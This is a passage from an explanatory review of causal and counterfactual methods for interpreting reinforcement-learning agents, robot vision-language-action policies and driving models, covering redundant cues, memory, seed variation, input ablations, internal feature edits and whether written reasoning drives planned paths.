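Suppose that a driving agent stops at a railway crossing if it sees a red light or a lowered barrier, and that in ordinary play the two always appear together. With invented numbers, the agent stops this often:

| | Barrier down | Barrier up |
|---|---|---|
| Red light on | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Red light off | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Turning off the light or raising the barrier alone does not change the probability of stopping, but doing both lowers it by 0.96. A test that removes one object at a time would rate both as irrelevant, although they are the only objects the agent relies on. *Null importance* (2026) includes such a redundant pair in its synthetic tests of importance measures and notes that either member can be removed without losing information.

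The control is to vary the cues jointly and calculate their interaction:

P(both) − P(light only) − P(barrier only) + P(neither) = 0.98 − 0.98 − 0.98 + 0.02 = −0.96.

A value of zero means that the effects of the two cues add up, and a negative value means that one cue can at least partly replace the other. For an agent that stops only when it sees both cues, the result would be 0.98 − 0.02 − 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.96.

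Ten cues that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations, so testing every combination soon takes too many runs. Researchers can use fewer runs by first removing every suspected cue at once. If that changes the behaviour, they can restore the cues one at a time to see which one is enough to bring the original behaviour back.

Beylier and colleagues found a probable case of redundancy in their button-pressing task. The simulated arm receives an image of the buttons and information about its own joints and forces. When the buttons stay in the same places, the arm can find them from its joint angles without the image. Agents trained this way attended more to the joint and force information than to the image. This redundancy could explain why agents trained with moving buttons attended more to the buttons.

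However, the agents trained with moving buttons scored much worse, averaging −4.5 compared with 76.4 for the fixed-button agents, so the two groups differed in skill as well as in what they had to look at. To find out which inputs the fixed-button agents need, a researcher could test them with the buttons hidden, with the joint readings frozen, and with both changes at once.

### Agents that remember the unedited past

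Editing the current image does not change an agent's memory. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) lists this as one limitation of saliency methods, which were not designed for agents with memory.

Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent seemed to give hardly any attention to the approaching ball. But their method blurs the ball only in the current frame, and the agent's memory may already have held the ball's course. An agent like this could rely heavily on the ball even if blurring it in one frame barely changes what the agent does.

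Greydanus and colleagues also tried to measure the importance of memory directly, by shrinking all the numbers in it by 1% and recording how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. As they acknowledge, the agent might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. Shrinking the network's encoding of the current image by 1% as well would show whether the effect is specific to memory.

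The best control is to make the edit at the start of the episode, so that the agent's memory forms from edited images. But the agent may then act differently and end up somewhere else, which makes the two runs hard to compare. To avoid this, the researcher can replay the actions from the unedited run while the agent receives the edited images, then read the agent's output at the moment of interest. This works as long as the edit doesn't end the game before then.

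Let x and m be the original image and memory, and x′ and m′ the image and memory from the edited run. Three comparisons are useful:

- **Image and memory:** z(x′, m′) − z(x, m)
- **Image alone:** z(x′, m) − z(x, m)
- **Memory alone:** z(x, m′) − z(x, m)

If changing the image alone has little effect but changing both the image and the memory has a large effect, the agent was relying at least partly on what it remembered. If changing either one alone has little effect but changing both has a large effect, the image and the memory are redundant cues, like the light and the barrier. Changing only one combines an image and a memory that do not belong together, so an odd result from that comparison deserves less trust than a result from changing both.

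### Differences between training runs

Two agents with the same design and training procedure can learn different things. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent, trained to find a yellow line, went for a yellow gem more often than a red line, which suggested that it had learned colour more than shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated this result by training more than 1,000 agents. They used a small maze without dead ends, which cut training time on a graphics processor from 40 hours to 40 minutes.

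Each of their first experiments tested 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which determined the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original study, but several had no preference and still navigated well. When the line was green, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem. A researcher who tested only one of these agents could have concluded either that agents go by colour or that they go by shape.

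Testing one agent for longer does not solve this. If n agents each complete m trials, the variance of their average preference is

(variance between agents) / n + (variance between trials) / (n · m).

If agents' true preferences have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, testing one agent 1,000 times estimates the average preference across agents with a standard error of about 20 points. Testing ten agents 100 times each reduces the standard error to about 6.5 points with the same number of trials.

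Rare behaviour takes many more agents to find. If a fraction p of training runs produces an unusual agent, the chance of finding none among n agents is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 10%, that chance is about 35% with ten agents and falls below 5% with 29. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line, and only one moved competently but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. At a rate of 1 in 512, a researcher would need to train more than 1,500 agents for a 95% chance of seeing another.

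These numbers matter for claims about an algorithm or a game. A claim about one particular agent should be tested on that agent, because results from others trained in the same way may not apply to it.

### Factors that the agent does not use

Researchers choose which factors to change, and they naturally choose ones that people have names for, but the agent may use something else. Greydanus and colleagues noticed that some partly trained Ms. Pacman agents seemed to track the corridors instead of Pacman. Pacman eats the dots as it moves, so the corridors it has visited look different, and the agents may have been able to work out roughly where it was from the corridors alone. Researchers could test this by putting the dots back behind Pacman, but they would only think to do so if they already suspected that the agents were using the corridors.

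In the maze, "colour or shape" also turned out to be a poor description. The agents receive each image as separate red, green and blue channels. A yellow object appears in both the red and the green channel, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either. On a black background, the rival descriptions predict different choices:

| What the agent looks for | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem | Red line or green line |
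|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow things | Gem | Gem | No preference |
| Lines | Line | Line | No preference |
| A line in the red channel | Line | Gem | Red |
| A line in the green channel | Gem | Line | Green |

An agent that uses only the green channel cannot see a red line, and a green line looks the same to it as the yellow line from training. It would therefore seem to go by colour in the test with the red line and by shape in the test with the green one.

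The test in the last column distinguishes the channel descriptions from the other two. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek ran it on 100 agents, roughly equal numbers preferred each line, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. An agent's preference between the two lines also predicted its choice between the red line and the gem, accounting for 56% of the variation between agents (R² = 0.56). The researchers had expected a closer fit. Some agents matched none of these descriptions. One preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

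Unexplained variation in an agent's action scores can reveal that a factor is missing. If the agent has no memory, its scores depend only on the latent states behind its frame stack, so a complete list of latent factors, combined in the right way, would predict the scores perfectly. A researcher can set many factors at random, record the agent's scores, and see how well the suspected factors predict them in new scenes. If a lot of variation remains, either the agent uses something that isn't on the list or it combines the factors in a way that the prediction doesn't allow for. The factors have to vary independently for this to work. In recorded play of Pong, the position of the opponent's paddle would predict the actions of an agent that responds only to the ball, because the paddle follows the ball.

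## Robot policies tested in simulation

A robot policy has to turn images of a three-dimensional scene into continuous movements, whereas an Atari agent views a flat screen and chooses from a short list of joystick actions. Robot policies often also follow a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and those that do are called vision-language-action (VLA) policies.

One example is π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran it on a simulated arm with one camera in front, one overhead and one on the wrist. Each movement consists of eight numbers, seven for the joint angles and one for the gripper. The policy plans 16 movements at a time. The arm carries out the first eight movements in 0.4 seconds, and then the policy plans again from new images.

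Robot policies don't choose from a short list of actions that can be compared, so researchers usually measure the distance between two planned movements, or let the robot finish and record whether it succeeds. Repainting the image is also harder than in Atari. If a cup moves towards a camera, it looks bigger, hides different things and casts its shadow somewhere else, and the views from the other cameras have to change to match. A simulator makes all these changes when it redraws the scene from its latent state.

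Robot scenes also have latent factors that matter little in Atari games, such as lighting, surface textures and camera position. Changing any one of these can alter almost every pixel without changing the task. A policy that bases its actions on the cup should still reach for it on a different tablecloth or under a brighter lamp.

LIBERO, a popular collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, lets a researcher choose the objects, set the starting positions of the objects and the arm, and return to the same start as often as necessary. The researcher can also change the textures, lights and cameras by editing the scene description. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, a researcher can place cars and pedestrians, switch traffic lights, change the weather and mount cameras anywhere on the agent's car.

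### Blurring patches and measuring the change in movement

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether a policy relies on the objects in its task or on the background. Their Interventional Significance Score (ISS) is a saliency map for movements:

1. Record the movement a* that the policy plans from the original images.
2. Divide each image into a 16 × 16 grid, which gives 768 patches across the three cameras.
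3. Choose patches at random, blur them all at once, and record the new movement aₖ.
4. Repeat this with N random masks, and credit each squared change in movement to every patch that the mask blurred.

The score of patch i is

ISS(i) = Σₖ (1 − mₖ(i)) · ‖aₖ − a*‖² / (N(1 − p)),

where mₖ(i) is 1 if mask k leaves the patch sharp and 0 if it blurs it, and p is the probability of leaving a patch sharp.

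The squared change has a theoretical basis if the policy's movements follow a bell curve of fixed width σ around a mean μ. The KL divergence between the original and altered distributions, a standard measure of how different they are, then equals ‖μ − μ′‖² / 2σ², where μ′ is the altered mean. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning can fail when there are several good ways to move. For example, if an arm can pass an obstacle on either side, blurring an unimportant patch might switch the plan from left to right and produce a very large squared change.

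The scores are useful for ranking patches, but the size of a score means little by itself because it includes the effect of all the other patches that the same masks blurred. If a typical mask changes the movement by 0.10 and blurring the cup adds another 0.04, the cup's patch scores about 0.14, but a patch of wall that the policy ignores still scores about 0.10.

The random choice of masks also affects the ranking. Zhang and colleagues used 100 masks and set p to 0.3, but the paper describes p in one place as the share of patches kept and in another as the share masked, so each mask blurred either 70% or 30% of the patches. In both cases, the number of masks that blur a given patch varies by about 5 from patch to patch, but the formula divides by the expected number instead of the actual one. This alone makes scores vary by about 7% if masks blur 70% of the patches, or 15% if they blur 30%,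 which could rank some patches of wall above patches that matter slightly more.

The Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR) condenses the map into one number. The simulator in this study, RLBench, labels which parts of each image show the robot, which show objects and surfaces that the task needs, and which show neither. The last group, such as walls, reflections and unrelated objects, is the nuisance region. If H is the set of patches that hold the top k% of the total importance, then

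NMR@k = (number of patches in H that lie in the nuisance region) / (number of patches in H),

averaged over images. If 12 of 40 important patches lie on the wall, the ratio is 0.3.

### How well the ratio tracked success

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 18 tasks and tested it on those and 23 new ones, with 25 trials per task for each of five random seeds. The model succeeded in 59.1% of trials on the fine-tuning tasks and 24.0% on the new ones. Across all 41 tasks, a higher NMR went with a lower success rate. The correlation was strongest at k = 10, one of five cut-offs they tried, where it was −0.77, so NMR accounts for about 59% of the variation in success rate at that cut-off.

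That is a strong relationship, but it doesn't show that relying on the background caused the failures. Tasks with small objects may be harder, and the nuisance region covers more of their images, so even randomly chosen patches would give a higher ratio. Comparing each ratio with the share of the image that the nuisance region covers would correct for this. The analysis also pools familiar and new tasks. If the new tasks have both more failures and higher ratios, the correlation could be strong even if the ratio didn't predict which new tasks fail more often.

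A further experiment changed the texture or shape of things in the nuisance region, or put patches over them, in images from 1,000 episodes. Changes in the ISS map correlated with changes in the planned movement at 0.64 to 0.78, compared with 0.49 to 0.64 for attention weights. ISS has an advantage on this test because it also measures changes in movement.

Zhang and colleagues computed all the maps offline by editing images. They ran the robot in the simulator only to measure success, and the scene never changed in response to an edit. This method carries the usual risk that a network reacts oddly to blurred images. It also doesn't show whether a change in the planned movement would affect the task's success, since an arm that starts a centimetre too far left may correct itself a moment later.

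### Running the robot on with altered inputs

*IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) measured whether the robot still finishes its task, using the OpenVLA-OFT policy on 30 LIBERO tasks. The policy takes four kinds of input: a scene camera, a wrist camera, readings of the arm's position, and the instruction.

They first recorded one successful run of each task and split it into phases, mostly four or five, at points where the arm's movements changed. A block is one input during one phase, such as "wrist camera, phase 2". To remove a block, they replaced that input throughout the phase with an average image, an average arm position or an empty instruction. They then reran the task from the same start, and the policy received its other inputs from wherever the arm had moved in the new run.

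Each block's credit is its Shapley value, a way of sharing out a result that comes from game theory. The researchers begin with every block replaced, restore the blocks one at a time in random order, and rerun the task after each step. If V(S) is the chance of success when only the blocks in S have their real inputs, the credit for block b is

φ(b) = average over orders of [V(blocks restored before b, plus b) − V(blocks restored before b)].

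With 20 blocks, there are 1,048,576 possible sets to test. Kim and Park sampled 128 orders, which took 128 × 21 = 2,688 runs. The runs within each order shared a random seed, so the comparisons were paired.

The most important input changed between phases in 25 of the 30 tasks. In LIBERO-Goal, the instruction mattered most near the beginning, while the wrist camera and arm position became more important later. A claim that a policy "relies on the wrist camera" may therefore be true of only part of a task.

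Kim and Park then compared several ways of ranking the blocks. They replaced the top one to five blocks and measured how much success the robot lost, then kept only those blocks and measured how much success it regained. Higher is better on both measures:

| Ranking by | Success lost | Success regained |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value from whole runs | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Replacing one block at a time in whole runs | 0.780 | 0.017 |
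| Change in the next movement | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Rankings based on the next movement were much better than random, but rankings based on whole runs identified more of the inputs the robot needed. The comparison somewhat favours the Shapley values because they come from the same replacements and measure of success. The low numbers in the last column show that five blocks are rarely enough to complete a task.

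Inputs from different phases could sometimes substitute for each other. Among pairs of blocks where this seemed to happen, the later block added 0.025 to the chance of success when the earlier one was intact and 0.082 when it was missing. Most of this difference arose because the researchers selected pairs in which the later block helped more when the earlier one was missing. Fresh runs of 38 such pairs gave a better test. The later block still helped less when the earlier one was intact (interaction −0.066, 95% interval −0.106 to −0.029), so the redundancy seems real.

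The robot could also succeed without returning to its original path. In these redundant pairs, the arm was on average 2.4 cm off course early and 10.5 cm off later, yet the later input often enabled the robot to complete the task. Comparing paths alone would have counted many of these runs as failures to recover.

### Removing obstacles from the scene

Kim and Park changed only the policy's input. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) changed the simulated world itself. After a simulated car crashed on a track with obstacles, they removed some of the obstacles and let the car's neural controller drive again. The method treats the controller as a black box, so it would work for one that acts from images.

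Their explanations come in two kinds. A sufficient explanation is a smallest set of obstacles that still produces the same crash on an otherwise empty track. A necessary explanation is a smallest set whose removal from the full track prevents that crash.

In the paper's example, the car crashes into obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone doesn't prevent the crash, because obstacle 1 can take its place. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, although those two obstacles couldn't have caused it by themselves. The same kind of redundancy hid the effect of the light and the barrier at the railway crossing.

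An engineer needs a sufficient explanation to reproduce a fault and a necessary one to prevent it. However, Yaacov and colleagues count a crash as prevented if the car no longer fails in the same way, and they distinguish crashes by the obstacle involved. A set of obstacles could therefore count as a necessary explanation even if removing it made the car hit something else.

### A new instruction for the same scene

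With a VLA policy, a researcher can change the instruction while keeping the scene the same, a test that has no equivalent in Atari. If a robot picks up the tomato sauce because the instruction names it, it should pick up the barbecue sauce when the instruction names that instead.

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran this test in LIBERO-Object, which has ten scenes with six objects each. They kept each scene's starting arrangement but changed the instruction to name a different object that the robot could see and reach. Every object also appeared in the training data. They tested two VLA policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two "world-action models", FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how the scene will change.

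| Policy | Went for the newly named object | Went for the original object |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |

All four policies succeed at least 98% of the time in LIBERO-Object with the usual instructions. This shows that they can handle the objects, but not that they follow the instructions. Each training scene always came with the same target, just as the coin in CoinRun was always at the end of the level, so a policy could learn to recognise the scene and ignore which object the instruction named. A heatmap that highlighted the tomato sauce would look correct under the original instruction whether or not the policy used the instruction.

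The policies did use language to some extent. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success in LIBERO-Object fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. Replacing only the nouns with random ones left success at 96.6%. The effect was far greater in LIBERO-Goal, where a random sentence reduced success from 98.0% to 11.7%. All the tasks in LIBERO-Goal share one scene, so the picture doesn't indicate which task to perform.

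A drop in success when a random sentence replaces the instruction is weak evidence that a policy understands its instruction, because the random sentence may just disrupt the network. Asking for a different object is a better test, since a policy that goes by the scene instead of the instruction will still reach for the original object.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to identify the new target from the internal activity of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The probe was almost always right, even though the networks seldom acted on this information. The probe's success is not very surprising, since it used the part of the activity that belongs to the words of the instruction. But the result shows why finding a concept inside a network is not enough to explain the robot's behaviour.

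### Changing features inside the network

A researcher can also change the internal activity directly and let the robot carry on. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, did this with features from a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity h as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Multiplying the strength zᵢ of one feature by α changes the activity to

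h′ = h + (α − 1) · zᵢ · dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the pattern of activity that the feature stands for. Setting α to 0 removes the feature, setting it to 1 changes nothing, and larger values amplify it. The edit leaves in place whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. This matters because the autoencoder's own version of the activity, used on its own, cut the success of a policy called OpenVLA from 68.0% to 34.8% even at the best layer.

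Jin and colleagues used the path of the robot's gripper, without the network's features, to find events such as approaching, grasping or releasing an object. They then selected features whose activity rose or fell at those moments, removed them one at a time, and ran the LIBERO tasks again. For comparison, they also removed the features that were most active over whole tasks, and others chosen at random.

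| Where the feature was | No change | Event features | Most active features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 vision-language part, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 movement part, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
| π0.5 movement part, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

In OpenVLA, the event features mattered more than the others. In the part of π0.5 that produces movements, removing almost any highly active feature stopped the robot from working, so whether a feature was linked to an event made no difference. In both, removing event features chosen for one task harmed other tasks about as much as the original task, so it would be wrong to call one of them "the grasping feature" just because it becomes active at a grasp.

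Milder edits could change how the robot did a task without making it fail. Amplifying one feature in π0.5 by half made the arm lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher, and all 30 trials succeeded. Another feature raised the lift by 7.2 cm on a different task, and all 20 trials succeeded. The researchers had picked the first feature at random, so they did not need their event ranking to find it.

These edits show that a feature inside the network affects the arm's movement, but not what in the scene controls that feature. To connect the scene to the movement, a researcher could move the bowl in the simulator, check that the feature changes as expected, and then restore the feature's old value to see whether the arm returns to its old movement.

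### Written reasoning in driving models

Some driving models write out their reasons before they plan a path, for example "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down". The model might have planned the same path without this sentence, so the sentence may not explain the path. Researchers can test separately whether the path depends on the written reasoning and whether the reasoning and the path both change when the pedestrian is removed.

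Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four such models. They kept the images the same and altered the text, for instance by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", and had the model plan a path from the altered text. Because any change of wording can affect a network slightly, they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

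Δ = (change in path with altered meaning) − (change in path with a paraphrase).

Altering the meaning changed the path only a little compared with blanking out the cameras. This pattern held across the models and benchmarks.

Blanking out the cameras is a drastic change, so an effect much smaller than that one can still matter. The images and the text may also be redundant with each other. If the images show a pedestrian, the model should brake even when the text describes the road as clear. The small effect counts against the claim that the written reason alone determines the path, but changing the image and the text together would show whether the text can replace the information from the cameras.

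In the other test, Manalu and colleagues edited recorded camera images to erase the object that the model had named, then had three of the models write new reasoning and plan again. The program they used also removes shadows and reflections, because a red glow on the road could still reveal an erased car. People rated its results 4.61 out of 5 on average. The researchers then discarded images with visible traces of the object, leaving 104 to 164 objects per model. They conclude from both kinds of test that the models' reasoning is only weakly connected to their driving.

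Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, tried to strengthen this connection through training. They first compared a driving model, Alpamayo, on 200 examples before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often planned better paths even when its reasoning had not improved or had become worse.

They then trained a separate network, Pinocchio, to judge whether the reasoning matches the scene and whether each step follows from the one before, and used its scores as a reward. On images with rare hazards painted in, the resulting model was 1.6 times as responsive as a leading existing model. But Foutter and colleagues point out that consistent reasoning is not necessarily faithful. A model could write a coherent account and still compute its path in some other way.

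Both studies edit images instead of a simulated scene, and there may be no published experiment yet that tests written reasoning by changing the scene. CARLA would be well suited to such an experiment. A researcher could save the simulation just before a model brakes "for the pedestrian" and run three copies: one unchanged, one without that pedestrian, and one without a different pedestrian of similar size who is walking away from the road. If the written reason is right, the car should brake in every copy except the second.

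### From simulated to physical robots

A camera in a real kitchen picks up noise, reflections and clutter that a simulator may render poorly or leave out. A policy might therefore rely on a cue that exists only in the simulator or only in the real kitchen. Two of these studies repeated part of their work on physical robots.

Jiang and colleagues changed the instruction in six real scenes to name a different object. π0.5 still went for the original object in 80.8% of trials and went for the newly named one in 10.8%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 94.2% and 4.2%. The fault they found in LIBERO is therefore not just a product of simulated images.

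Their internal measurements agreed less well. They estimated how much the instruction contributed to the movement from the network's attention weights and the information those weights pass on. For π0.5, the instruction's share was between 25.6% and 27.9% in LIBERO, about 1.7% in RoboTwin, another simulator, and 9.7% on the physical robot. Measuring this share in only one simulator would have given a poor idea of its value on the real robot, even though the robot's behaviour was similar.

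Jin and colleagues instructed a physical arm to approach either red or yellow chips, and swapped the chips' positions between trials so that it could not succeed by repeating one movement. Suppressing features in a late layer of π0.5 left the gripper farther from the named chips. The effects in earlier layers were less clear. They tested only a limited range of edit strengths, because a slightly stronger edit could turn normal behaviour into complete failure in the simulator, and a real arm that moves violently could injure someone.

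Neither study tested the same policy in both settings. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned their physical robots' policies on real data, and Jin and colleagues trained new autoencoders on recordings from the real arm. The results show that similar training can produce similar faults, but not that a test in a simulator can predict what a particular physical robot will do. To learn whether it can, researchers would have to build a simulated copy of a real scene, make the same changes in both (move the cup, dim the lamp, name another object), and compare how the same policy responds.
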